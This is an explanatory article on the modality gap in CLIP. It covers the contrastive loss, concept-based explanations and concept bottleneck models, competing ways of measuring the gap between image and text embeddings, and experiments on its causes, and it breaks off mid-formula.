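# The Modality Gap in CLIP and the Faithfulness of Image-Level and Text-Defined Concepts

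## What does CLIP compute, and what is a concept-based explanation?

CLIP, short for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training, is a pair of neural networks that OpenAI released in January 2021. One converts an image into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, and the other converts text into a vector of the same length. OpenAI trained the two together on 400 million captioned images from the internet, so that an image and its caption receive similar vectors. A program can then compare any image with any text by comparing their vectors.

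This makes CLIP attractive for interpretability research, the study of how neural networks reach their outputs. An image classifier may label a photograph "zebra" without explanation. If the classifier runs on CLIP's image vectors, and the vector for this photograph is close to the vector for the word "stripes", a researcher has something like a reason in plain English. However, image vectors and text vectors occupy separate regions of the shared space. This separation is called the modality gap, and some researchers conclude from it that explanations should use concepts defined by images rather than words. Evaluating that conclusion requires knowing what CLIP computes and how concept-based explanations work.

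### Two encoders and one loss

CLIP's image encoder is a convolutional network or a vision transformer, depending on the version, and its text encoder is a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. Each encoder turns its input into a vector called an embedding, which has between 512 and 1,024 entries in OpenAI's released models. CLIP scales every embedding to length one, so they all lie on the surface of a sphere and differ only in direction.

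The measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(x, y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{\lVert x \rVert \, \lVert y \rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, so for unit-length embeddings it is just the dot product.

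The training procedure in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, is a matching game. Each step takes a batch of N image-caption pairs (32,768 in the original training) and computes the cosine between every image and every caption. The loss, the quantity that training drives down, is low when each image is closer to its own caption than to the other captions, and each caption closer to its own image than to the other images. With $x_i$ for the i-th image embedding and $y_i$ for the embedding of its caption,

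$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{e^{x_i\cdot y_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{x_i\cdot y_j/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{x_i\cdot y_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{x_j\cdot y_i/\tau}}\right)$$

The first logarithm is for choosing a caption given an image, and the second is for choosing an image given a caption, which is why the loss is called "symmetric". The temperature τ sets how strongly small differences in cosine similarity affect the loss.

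Take a batch of three photographs, of a cardinal, a heron and a sparrow, each with its caption, and suppose that the encoders yield these cosines (the numbers are illustrative):

| | "a cardinal" | "a heron" | "a sparrow" |
|---|---|---|---|
| cardinal photo | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| heron photo | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| sparrow photo | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.27 |

The temperature starts at 0.07. Dividing the cardinal's row by 0.07 gives 4.29, 2.86 and 3.14, and exponentiating gives about 72.6, 17.4 and 23.2. The correct caption's share is 64%, for a loss of −log 0.64, or 0.44. The correct caption's share is 72% for the heron photo (a loss of 0.33) and 53% for the sparrow photo (0.63), so the average loss over the rows is 0.47. The same calculation down the columns also gives 0.47, so the loss for the whole batch is 0.47. Assigning the three captions equal probability would give a loss of log 3, about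 1.10. Training then adjusts both encoders to raise the diagonal entries relative to the others in their rows and columns.

The temperature is also learned, with a floor of 0.01. At that floor, the same nine cosines give the sparrow photo's caption a probability of 98% instead of 53%, so gaps of a few hundredths are enough for near-certainty. Only the differences between cosines matter, so adding the same constant to all nine leaves the loss unchanged. A matching pair with a cosine of 0.30 is about 73 degrees apart, but the loss can still be low if the wrong pairings are further apart. The formula doesn't directly require a photograph and its caption to have the same embedding.

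A trained CLIP can classify images without any labelled examples of the classes, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes each class name into a template such as "A photo of a {class}.", embeds the sentences and the image, and picks the class whose sentence has the highest cosine with the image. This is the same comparison as in the cardinal's row of the table, with class names in place of captions. The result depends only on how the sentences rank for that image, not on the absolute size of the cosines.

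### Concept vectors and their sources

An embedding is hard to read directly, because its individual entries rarely correspond to anything a person would recognise. Concept-based explanation looks for directions instead. It relies on the idea that networks encode many features as combinations of a shared set of directions, so that one direction might stand for stripes and another for snow. A direction that stands for one human-understandable property is a concept vector. The score of an image x for a concept with vector c is usually the projection of the image's embedding f(x) onto it,

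$$\text{score} = \frac{f(x)\cdot c}{\lVert c \rVert^2}$$

which for unit-length vectors is the cosine similarity once more. *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) stacks the concept vectors into a matrix, a "concept bank", so that a single multiplication yields an image's scores for every concept.

The easiest way to get concept vectors is to use CLIP's text encoder, because no one has to collect or label images. In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) feed it the word "stripes" and use the output as the concept vector for stripes. They choose the words using ConceptNet, a public graph of everyday knowledge that records, for example, that a cat has whiskers and sharp claws.

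A concept vector can also come from a set of example images. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) run photographs of striped objects and random photographs through the network, then train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of internal activations. The vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary is the concept activation vector, or CAV. Some of their concepts needed only 30 images from a search engine. A weakness they point out is that any set of images produces a CAV, even a random one. They therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times against different random images, and discard concepts whose results are inconsistent. A CAV also reflects whatever its examples have in common. When they sorted pictures of stripes by a CAV for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, presumably because executives wear suits.

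The remaining way to obtain concept vectors is to learn them from image embeddings alone, without words or labels. A researcher stacks many image embeddings into a matrix A and approximates it as a product ZD, where the rows of D are concept vectors and Z records how much of each concept every image contains. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) points out that the common methods differ only in the constraints they put on Z and D. Clustering assigns each image to exactly one concept, whose vector is typically the average of the cluster. Non-negative matrix factorisation allows mixtures but forbids negative entries, so concepts cannot cancel each other. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a very large dictionary of concepts and uses only a few of them for any given image.

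Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, apply an SAE to CLIP's image embeddings. For an embedding a with d entries and a dictionary of h concepts, with h much larger than d, it computes

$$\mathrm{SAE}(a) = W_D^{\top}\,\phi\!\left(W_E^{\top} a\right)$$

The encoder matrix $W_E$ maps the embedding to h numbers, and φ sets the negative ones to zero, giving the concept activations. The decoder matrix $W_D$ then reconstructs the embedding as a sum of its h rows, the concept vectors, weighted by these activations. Training penalises the squared error between SAE(a) and a, plus a multiple of the sum of the activations. The second penalty pushes most activations to zero. Rao and colleagues note that this training doesn't guarantee that the concept vectors mean anything to a person, although they find that the vectors often do.

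Concepts from an SAE or from clustering have no names until someone labels them. The source of a concept's vector matters for the modality gap. A concept is text-defined if its vector or score starts from a word's embedding, and image-level if its vector is computed from images, even if someone names it later. A CAV is therefore an image-level concept, even though the person who gathered the striped photographs already had the word "striped" in mind.

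### From concept scores to a class

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) builds the explanation into the classifier. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020), one function predicts concept scores from the image, and a second predicts the class from those scores alone. The paper's bird model used CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. Its second function was a single linear layer. The best bottleneck variant misidentified the species in 19.9% of cases, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network.

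Three concepts are enough to show the mechanism. Suppose the concept layer scores a photograph at 0.9 for "red breast", 0.8 for "crest" and 0.1 for "black wings", and the linear layer has learned the following (again illustrative) weights:

| | red breast | crest | black wings | total for this photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| northern cardinal | +2 | +2 | −2 | 3.2 |
| scarlet tanager | +2 | −2 | +2 | 0.4 |
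| blue jay | −2 | +2 | 0 | −0.2 |

The cardinal's total is 2 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.8 − 2 × 0.1 = 3.2, the highest of the three, so the model answers "northern cardinal". The explanation is the list of terms in that sum, with 1.8 from the red breast, 1.6 from the crest and −0.2 from the black wings. A user who disagrees can edit the scores. Changing "crest" to 0 and "black wings" to 0.9 lowers the cardinal's total to 0 and raises the tanager's to 3.6. Koh and colleagues found that correcting concept mistakes in this way substantially improved accuracy.

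A concept can have a high score and still contribute little to the model's answer. For one CUB photograph, *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) lists the concept of a solid-coloured breast with a score of 0.99 and a contribution of zero.

Koh and colleagues trained their concept layer on human labels. Because the raw annotations were noisy, they took a majority vote within each species. If most crows in the data had black wings, every crow received the label "black wings". *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) reports that some photographs therefore have labels for body parts that are hidden from view. Its user study included only images in which the relevant parts were visible.

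CLIP removes the need for concept labels. *CLIP-QDA* (Kazmierczak, Berthier and colleagues, 2023) takes a list of concepts, computes the cosine between each image and each phrase, and feeds those cosines to a simple classifier. The scores no longer run neatly from 0 to 1. On a toy set of cats and cars, the cosines for "Pointy-eared" have two peaks, at a lower value for the cars and a higher value for the cats, so a score can be interpreted only by comparing it with other images' scores. The arithmetic after the concept layer can be as simple as in the bird table, but a score like the 0.8 for "crest" now depends on where a text encoder places the word.

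### The dispute

Several earlier concept bottleneck models (CBMs) used GPT-3's descriptions of each class as concepts. *DCBM* instead takes its concepts from image regions that a segmentation or detection network cuts out. Prasse, Knab and colleagues (2025) object that text adds nuances which a pure image classifier does not contain. They argue that "only image-level concepts allow for true interpretability", since images and texts occupy distinct areas of CLIP's space.

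The separation between image and text embeddings can be measured, but the argument doesn't show that it makes the scores of words misleading. Zero-shot classification compares images with texts across the same separation, and it would be useless if distance alone spoiled the comparison. This is only a reason to doubt the conclusion, because ranking a few class names is easier than reporting whether a particular bird has a crest.

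Prasse and colleagues also use text. They name each of their visual concepts by finding the nearest word in CLIP's space, and they delete unwanted concepts, such as "stone", by their cosine with a text prompt. If the gap corrupts comparisons between image vectors and text vectors, it should corrupt those names too. They could fairly reply that a bad name doesn't change the classifier's sums, and that a reader can look at the image regions instead, but this doesn't help a reader who relies on the names.

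They count Rao and colleagues as supporting their view, but the evidence is mixed. Rao and colleagues do start from images, but they object to predefined concepts because nobody knows whether the network can detect them. They also report, with some surprise, that their image-derived directions align well with the text embeddings of matching words, which would be unexpected if the two kinds of vector were largely unrelated. Image-derived concepts also have problems. Rocchi and colleagues note that small changes to an SAE's size, sparsity or training can produce a very different dictionary with a similar reconstruction error, and it is hard to see how all of these dictionaries could be the one true account of the model.

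Classification accuracy does not show whether concept scores match their assigned meanings. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) warns that predictions can be accurate even when the scores do not match. When Yuksekgonul and colleagues replaced vectors from labelled images with vectors from CLIP's text encoder, accuracy on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs in 100 classes, rose from 52.0% to 60.0%. However, the text version used 527 concepts and the image version used 170, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the vectors' source.

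The phrase "true interpretability" could mean that the score for "crest" rises when a crest is in the picture, or that the model used the crest to reach its answer. A concept can meet either condition without meeting the other, and the source of its vector might matter for only one of them.

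## What is the modality gap and how is it measured?

Researchers measure the separation between image and text embeddings in several ways, which can give conflicting results for the same model. The choice of measure matters for explanations because a concept's name depends on which word lies closest to a single vector, while the most common measure of the gap compares only the average image embedding with the average text embedding.

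### The 2022 observation

Liang, Zhang and colleagues named the modality gap in *Mind the Gap* (2022). They fed matched pairs into four pretrained models: CLIP (photographs and captions), VideoCLIP (videos and text), ConVIRT (medical images and text) and CLASP (amino-acid sequences and text). They projected the embeddings, which had 512 or 768 entries, onto two dimensions and drew a line between the members of each pair. The two kinds of input formed separate clouds in all four models. The clouds were separate even in models with random weights, so training alone cannot explain the gap.

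The plots use UMAP and singular value decomposition (SVD). UMAP is designed to keep near neighbours together and can distort the distances between clusters, so its plots are a poor guide to the size of a gap. SVD gives a linear projection, so if a straight line separates two clouds of points in the plot, a flat boundary also separates them in the full space. This makes the SVD plots the stronger evidence.

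To put a number on the gap, Liang and colleagues took 5,000 image-caption pairs from MSCOCO, a collection of everyday photographs with captions written by people. They subtracted the mean text embedding from the mean image embedding to get the gap vector:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i$$

In CLIP, the distance between the average image embedding and the average caption embedding was 0.82. This is large, since two points on a sphere of radius one can be at most 2 apart. But it can't be converted into the angle between a typical image and a typical caption, because the average of many unit vectors lies inside the sphere.

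The number of dimensions in the embedding has little effect on the gap. Liang and colleagues trained four models with CLIP's objective on Conceptual Captions 3M, a set of about three million web images with captions. The gap was 0.3545 with 64 dimensions, 0.3440 with 128, 0.3377 with 256 and 0.3512 with 512. All four are less than half the 0.82 they found in OpenAI's CLIP. The version of CLIP they plotted also has 512 dimensions, so something else must explain most of that difference. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) describes other experiments in which no gap arose in low dimensions. Both results could hold if the gap disappears only below 64 dimensions, although the training set-ups may also have differed in ways that matter.

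### What the distance between means leaves out

The length of the gap vector is easy to compute and most papers report it. Expanding its square shows what goes into it:

$$\lVert\Delta\rVert^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} x_i\cdot x_j + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} y_i\cdot y_j - \frac{2}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} x_i\cdot y_j$$

These are the average cosine among images, the average cosine among texts, and twice the average cosine between images and texts. The last average covers every image paired with every text and gives correct captions no extra weight, so shuffling the captions would not change the result.

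Two birds on a circle are enough to show the consequence. The image embeddings stay fixed, and the captions take one of two arrangements:

| | cardinal | heron | mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| images | (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.8, 0.6) | (0, 0.6) |
| crossed captions | (−0.8, 0.6) | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 0.6) |
| shifted captions | (0.8, −0.6) | (−0.8, −0.6) | (0, −0.6) |

With the crossed captions, the distance between means is zero, but the cardinal photo has a cosine of −0.28 with "a cardinal" and 1 with "a heron", so a zero-shot classifier mislabels both birds. With the shifted captions, the distance between means is 1.2, and the classifier labels both birds correctly because each photo has a cosine of 0.28 with its own caption and −1 with the other. A gap of zero therefore doesn't imply alignment, and captions can be ranked correctly despite a large gap.

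More elaborate comparisons of the two clouds can also fail to detect mismatched pairs. *Multimodal Representation Alignment for Cross-modal Information Retrieval* (2025) adds the Wasserstein-2 distance, which measures the least effort needed to move one cloud of points onto the other. This distance reflects differences in shape that a comparison of means leaves out. However, the crossed captions occupy the same two points as the images, so their Wasserstein distance is also zero.

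Grassucci, Cicchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics*, therefore report a second number, the average cosine between each image and its own caption. It connects to the gap vector through a little algebra. For unit vectors, the squared distance between x and y is 2(1 − cos(x, y)). (Liang and colleagues call this expression the Euclidean distance, but it is the square of it.) Averaged over matched pairs, the squared distance splits into two parts:

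$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \lVert x_i-y_i\rVert^2 = \lVert\Delta\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \lVert (x_i-y_i)-\Delta\rVert^2$$

The gap vector is the offset that all pairs share, and the remaining term is what varies from pair to pair. Grassucci and colleagues trained models on MSCOCO with several losses, including NotAGap, an earlier attempt to shrink the gap. The table below shows the distances between means and the cosines they reported, and the other two columns are calculated from those values.

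| Training loss | Distance between means | Mean cosine of matched pairs | Mean squared distance of matched pairs | Part due to the gap vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, learned temperature | 0.47 | 0.34 | 1.32 | 0.22 |
| CLIP, fixed temperature | 0.12 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.01 |
| NotAGap | 0.17 | 0.11 | 1.78 | 0.03 |
| Grassucci and colleagues' loss | 0.03 | 0.77 | 0.46 | under 0.01 |

NotAGap is a real but milder case of the problem with the two birds. It brings the means much closer together than CLIP's usual loss does, but images end up further from their own captions.

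In the model trained with the usual loss, the gap vector accounts for only about a sixth of the squared distance between an image and its caption. This is hard to reconcile with the common simplification, used in *Closing the Modality Gap for Mixed Modality Search* (2025), that caption and image embeddings differ by roughly the same vector in every pair. Grassucci and colleagues defend a similar assumption by pointing out that the distance within a pair barely varies (mean 1.153, variance 0.004 on MSCOCO), but differences of equal length can still point in different directions. If every pair in their model differed by one constant vector of length 0.47, matched pairs would have a cosine of 0.89, not 0.34.

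The gap vector accounts for a larger share of the mean squared distance between matched pairs in OpenAI's CLIP, where the squared gap is 0.67. The mean squared distance is below 2 as long as matched pairs have a positive average cosine, so the gap's share is at least a third.

The cosine of matched pairs means little without the cosine of mismatched pairs for comparison. An encoder that mapped every input to a single point would give both matched and mismatched pairs a cosine of 1. Grassucci and colleagues warn that a loss which only pulls matched pairs together can produce this kind of collapse.

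The distance between means is also hard to interpret without knowing how spread out each modality's embeddings are. A distance of 0.5 is large if each cloud is 0.1 across, but modest if each spreads over half the sphere. *Two Effects, One Trigger* (Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Relative Modality Gap to account for both scale and pairing. It divides the average cosine distance between matched pairs by the sum of that distance and a term for the typical distances within each modality, so it lies between 0 and 1.

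Their results for models trained on CommonPool, a benchmark for filtering web data, show that the choice of measure can change a comparison. On MSCOCO, a model trained on the smallest pool without filtering and one trained on a filtered version of the largest had almost identical relative gaps, at 0.533 and 0.531, but their distances between means were 0.733 and 0.849. The gap also depends on the test data. For the model trained on the largest unfiltered pool, the distance between means was 0.875 on MSCOCO and 0.961 on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. Figures from different papers are therefore only loosely comparable.

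### Separability and individual dimensions

Researchers can also define the gap by whether a flat boundary can separate image embeddings from text embeddings. They train a linear classifier to tell the two apart and test it on embeddings it has not seen. The held-out test is essential in high dimensions because a flat boundary in 512 dimensions, for example, can split almost any 513 points into any two groups.

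*Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models* (2026) includes a good control for this, which is to shuffle the labels. Its classifier distinguished image tokens from caption tokens inside generative vision-language models with 99.9% accuracy, but only 49.1% with shuffled labels. (Tokens are the small pieces into which such a model divides its input.) The test used token embeddings rather than the final embeddings that CLIP compares, but it works for both.

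Separability is a poor measure of distance, because two clouds that barely clear each other get the same perfect score as two clouds on opposite sides of the sphere. It also differs from the gap vector. *One Geometry, Different Outcomes* (2026) points out that the distance between means captures only the average position of each cloud, while separability also depends on the clouds' spread and shape. If a flat boundary separates two clouds perfectly, their means must differ, but wide clouds can have different means and still overlap. Two clouds can even have the same mean without overlapping. For example, if the images sat at the two poles of the sphere and the texts all around the equator, both means would be zero, and a curved boundary could separate them but a flat one could not.

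To find which embedding entries separate images from texts, Schrodi and colleagues compared each entry's mean across images with its mean across texts on MSCOCO. Most entries had similar means in both modalities, but a few had very different ones, and two of those together separated the modalities perfectly. The entries with large differences vary a lot within one modality and hardly at all in the other.

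The share of the gap vector's squared length that comes from a few entries shows how concentrated the gap is, which the length alone does not. Suppose two of 512 entries have magnitude 0.5 and the other 510 have magnitude 0.015. The squared length is 2 × 0.25 + 510 × 0.000225, or about 0.61, and the two large entries contribute 81% of it.

The share depends on the coordinate axes, though. Rotating all the image and text embeddings together leaves every cosine, and so every classification, unchanged, but one such rotation would spread the same gap evenly over all 512 entries, and another would put the whole gap vector into one entry. The concentration that Schrodi and colleagues found is a fact about how trained models use their axes, and it doesn't make the gap smaller or geometrically simpler.

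Researchers disagree about whether those few entries account for the whole gap. Schrodi and colleagues report that the gap gradually closes as they delete the entries one by one, starting with the largest. Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings*, object that removing the few directions leaves the gap "wide open". They also find that the difference in means explains most of the separation but not the full mismatch between the two distributions. If they are right, image and text embeddings would still differ systematically after a correction that made their averages equal. The two groups may disagree partly because they removed different numbers of entries and partly because they count different things as closing the gap.

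### Which models have a gap?

The gap also appears in models other than OpenAI's original CLIP. Schrodi and colleagues measured it in 98 models, including OpenCLIP, MetaCLIP, EVA-CLIP and SigLIP. MetaCLIP is a reproduction of CLIP with openly documented data selection, and SigLIP is a Google model trained to classify each image-text pair separately as a match or a mismatch. In their comparison of CommonPool models, the distance between means ranged from 0.30 to 0.96. Dhimoïla and colleagues studied the gap in six encoders, including SigLIP and its 2025 successor, SigLIP 2. *On the Cone Effect and Modality Gap in Medical Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) applies the distance between means to medical models.

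There is also a theoretical reason to expect separation in the SigLIP family. *Global Minimizers of Sigmoid Contrastive Loss* (2025) considers an ideal model in which every matched pair has a positive cosine and every mismatched pair a negative one. It proves that a flat boundary then separates all the images from all but at most d of the texts, where d is the embedding dimension. SigLIP 2 was trained on roughly ten billion pairs and its embeddings have about a thousand dimensions, so at most about one text in ten million would be an exception. Real models only approximate this ideal, and the theorem doesn't establish how wide the separation is.

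However, not every contrastive model has a visible gap. *ViCLIP-OT* (2026), a study of Vietnamese image-text retrieval, found a clear gap of 0.58 in a model trained with SigLIP's objective, but its UMAP plots showed no apparent gap in a model trained with CLIP's objective. The gap also varies with architecture. In the comparison that used the Wasserstein distance, BLIP, an image-text model from Salesforce, consistently had the smallest gap, and pairings of separately trained image and text encoders had much larger ones.

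There is less evidence on whether the newest kind of multimodal embedding model has a modality gap. These models, such as VLM2Vec, adapt a large generative vision-language model to produce embeddings instead of training two separate encoders. Image and caption tokens are almost perfectly separated inside generative models, so a gap in these embeddings is plausible, but the adaptation could remove the separation before the final output.

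Larger encoders seem to shrink the gap. Char, Domingo-Enrich and Balestriero (2026), in *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance*, crossed five image encoders, from 10 to 352 million parameters, with six text encoders, from 3 to 145 million. They trained all 30 combinations from scratch, always with 512-entry embeddings, and measured the gap on MSCOCO for the models trained on Conceptual Captions 12M. The distance between means fell roughly steadily as either encoder grew, with a small rise for the two largest image encoders when the text encoder was also at its largest. (A figure caption in the same paper calls the curve "U-shaped", which suggests a stronger rise than the text describes.)

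More training data may instead widen the gap. In the unfiltered CommonPool models, the distance between means on MSCOCO was 0.733 for the smallest pool and 0.875 for the largest. These models may differ in more than their data, so this comparison is less controlled than the one across the grid of encoders.

The study of encoder size also produced the clearest disagreement between two measures. On the same models and dataset, a larger text encoder reduced the distance between means but moved matched images and captions further apart, especially when the image encoder was small. Since the squared distance within a pair is the squared gap plus the variation between pairs, that variation must have grown by more than the squared gap shrank. The models with larger text encoders would therefore look better aligned if judged by the gap vector alone, even though their captions were further from the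 images they describe.

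## Why do images and texts end up apart?

Researchers have blamed the modality gap on the encoders' random starting weights, low temperatures in the contrastive loss, the use of two separate encoders, and captions that omit most of what a photograph shows. These explanations conflict less than the papers suggest, because several of them describe parts of the same process. The cause matters for concepts because a researcher can subtract an offset that is the same for every image-text pair, but subtraction can't recover information about a feature, such as a bird's crest, that the captions rarely mentioned.

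### Random encoders start in separate cones

An untrained encoder maps all its inputs to a small region of the sphere, which Liang and colleagues call the cone effect. In a ResNet (a common convolutional network) with random weights, the cosine similarity between the embeddings of two photographs averaged 0.99. Random noise inputs also produce a cone, so the content of the data can't be the reason. Training widens the cone without removing it. In CLIP's trained encoders, the average was still 0.47 between photographs and 0.51 between captions.

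The cone comes from the nonlinear functions between a network's layers. ReLU, for example, sets every negative number to zero, so no two of its outputs can point in opposite directions. Liang and colleagues prove that a wide random layer with ReLU very probably raises the cosine between two inputs, unless they already point almost the same way. For very wide layers of the kind in their theorem, we can calculate that two perpendicular inputs have a cosine of about 0.61 after one layer, 0.83 after two and 0.92 after three.

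The random weights also determine where the cone points. When Liang and colleagues initialised a network 25 times and fed it the same data each time, they got 25 distinct clusters. The embeddings from an image encoder and a text encoder therefore start in separate clusters, as would those from two separately initialised image encoders given the same photographs.

One experiment tested how much the starting position matters by training two CLIP models from scratch on MSCOCO at a temperature of 0.01. In the ordinary model, the distance between the mean image and text embeddings rose from 1.19 before training to 1.30 after it. In the other, the text embeddings were first rotated onto the image embeddings, which cut the starting distance to 0.04, and training then increased it to 0.75. The starting weights clearly affect the final gap, but training can create a large gap even when the starting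 one is close to zero.

### Low temperatures make mistakes expensive

Liang and colleagues also took OpenAI's trained CLIP and moved the image and text embeddings towards each other. At CLIP's final temperature of 0.01, the loss was lowest at the original distance of 0.82 and rose as the gap closed. At higher temperatures, closing the gap lowered the loss, so the effect of closing it depends on the temperature. They moved the embeddings along only one line, so another arrangement could have a lower loss.

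A simulation with six image-text pairs on a three-dimensional sphere reproduced the effect. Two of the pairs were mismatched, meaning that each image was closer to the other's caption than to its own. Without the mismatches, the effect disappeared.

A smaller version shows why. Put two images 15 degrees apart on the equator of a globe. Nine times out of ten, each caption lies at the longitude of its own image, and one time in ten the captions are the wrong way round. Now move both captions north by the same angle. This opens a gap between images and captions, and it multiplies every cosine by the cosine of the latitude. The average loss is:

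| Latitude of the captions | Loss at temperature 0.01 | Loss at temperature 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0° (no gap) | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| 45° | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| 90° | 0.69 | 0.69 |

At a temperature of 0.01, moving the captions from the equator to 45 degrees cuts the loss on a wrong ranking from 3.44 to 2.50 and raises the loss on a correct ranking only from 0.03 to 0.09. Wrong rankings are rare, but the reduction in their loss outweighs the increase for correct rankings, so the overall loss is lower with some gap than with none. At a temperature of 0.1, mistakes add less to the loss, and the overall loss is lowest with no gap.

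In this example, a gap works like a higher temperature. It shrinks the differences between cosines and so makes the model's predictions less confident. Yaras, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining and Mitigating the Modality Gap in Contrastive Multimodal Learning*, derive the same relationship in a more general setting. They assume that images and texts lie on parallel slices of the sphere, at heights γ and −γ. With $h_x$ and $h_y$ for the unit vectors within each slice, the cosine of an image and a text is

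$$\cos(x,y) = (1-\gamma^2)\,h_x\cdot h_y - \gamma^2$$

The last term is the same for every pair, so the loss depends only on the cosines within the slices, multiplied by (1 − γ²)/τ. Once the model ranks the pairs correctly, training can reduce the loss further by lowering the temperature τ or by closing the gap. It does both, but the temperature falls faster, and the remaining loss is soon so small that the gap closes very slowly.

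Yaras and colleagues prove that in this setting the gap shrinks no faster than 1/(log t)², where t is training time. As t grows from 1,000 to 1,000,000, 1/(log t)² falls only to a quarter of its starting value. When they trained CLIP on 2,048 MSCOCO pairs, the gap followed this curve. In a separate set of models, the distance between the image and text means was 0.294 with a learned temperature. With the temperature fixed at 0.04, 0.07 and 0.1, the distance was 0.122, 0.033 and 0.019 respectively.

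The proof assumes that throughout training, every image has a higher cosine similarity with its own caption than with any other, by a fixed margin. A separate theorem shows that the gap grows at the start of training, when most pairs are mismatched. Its lower bound on the growth rate is proportional to the existing gap. The gap widened within ten steps in all 100 random initialisations of CLIP, by about 0.15 on average.

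This second theorem assumes that an untrained model spreads its embeddings evenly over the sphere, which is hard to reconcile with the cone effect. Yaras and colleagues justify the assumption on the grounds that each encoder's final layer is random, but a random linear layer would generally turn one narrow cone into another. The 100 trials are better evidence because they don't rely on this assumption.

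The equations also imply that γ shrinks roughly with the square of the temperature. CLIP's temperature falls sevenfold during training, so γ should fall about fiftyfold and leave almost none of the initial offset. OpenAI's CLIP still kept a large gap, so the idealised version must be missing something that matters in real training.

Shi, Welle and colleagues (2023), in *Towards understanding the modality gap in CLIP*, argue that training gets stuck in local minima, arrangements that no small change improves even though better ones exist further away. Their proof-of-concept experiments on a three-dimensional sphere showed that the attraction between matching pairs and the repulsion between the others can balance while images and texts are still apart. That balance doesn't always hold. When Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe (2024), in *It's Not a Modality Gap*, trained CLIP with three-dimensional embeddings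 on 1,000 MSCOCO pairs, the image and text clusters stretched into arcs, merged as rings and then spread over the whole sphere.

As further evidence that the loss can close the gap, Schrodi and colleagues optimised 1,000 random pairs of points directly in eight dimensions, without encoders. The Relative Modality Gap fell from 0.499 to 0.006. However, randomly paired points scattered over the whole sphere would give a starting value near 0.5. The test shows that the loss can match up scattered points, which is easier than bringing together two separate clouds.

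### Two image encoders and no captions

In their main experiment, Fahim and colleagues removed several suspected causes at once. They replaced CLIP's text encoder with a second image encoder and gave both encoders the same 2,048 photographs, so there was only one modality and no mismatched pair. Before training, they also shifted the second encoder's embeddings onto the first's. The distance between the two encoders' mean embeddings was then 0.00, and a linear classifier identified which encoder an embedding came from 50% of the time, no better than guessing.

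After 1,200 passes through the data, the loss had fallen from 4.83 to 0.00, and the classifier was 100% accurate. Fahim and colleagues conclude that the contrastive loss itself creates the separation, and propose calling it the "contrastive gap". But the distance between means was only 0.06, less than a tenth of the distance in OpenAI's CLIP. The experiment shows that a small, perfectly separable gap can arise without captions, but it doesn't explain a large gap.

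Schrodi and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same initial weights in both encoders. The distance between means still rose from 0.00 to 0.058. This is odd, because identical encoders given identical images and a symmetric loss should receive identical updates and never separate. The gap probably grew from rounding errors, which would fit Yaras and colleagues' result that early training amplifies an existing gap.

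They then removed some of the shared information by giving the second encoder a random crop of the photograph half the time. The final distance was 0.265, more than four times as large as before, even though they measured it on pairs of identical, uncropped photographs.

*On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, from July 2026, describes a similar experiment on handwritten digits. The two encoders again started with identical weights, but each received its own randomly rotated, cropped and noisy version of the digit. With the temperature fixed at 0.01, the means ended 0.75 apart, and a classifier separated the two encoders' outputs perfectly. At higher fixed temperatures the distance fell steadily, to 0.07 at a temperature of 0.09, where the classifier's accuracy dropped sharply towards 50%.

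The table puts these experiments beside Liang and colleagues' two training runs.

| Study | Inputs to the two encoders | Temperature | Distance before training | Distance after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | photographs and captions | 0.01 | 1.19 | 1.30 |
| Liang and colleagues | the same, with the gap removed at the start | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.75 |
| Fahim and colleagues | identical photographs | learned | 0.00 | 0.06 |
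| Schrodi and colleagues | identical photographs | learned | 0.00 | 0.058 |
| Schrodi and colleagues | photographs and, half the time, crops of them | learned | 0.00 | 0.265 |
| *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* | two altered versions of a digit | 0.01 | about 0 | 0.75 |
| *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* | two altered versions of a digit | 0.09 | about 0 | 0.07 |

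The 2026 analysis accounts for the effect of temperature by considering what happens to the loss as the temperature approaches zero. With $a_{ij}$ for the cosine between image i and caption j, the loss for image i becomes approximately

$$\mathcal{L}_i \approx \frac{\max_j a_{ij} - a_{ii}}{\tau}$$

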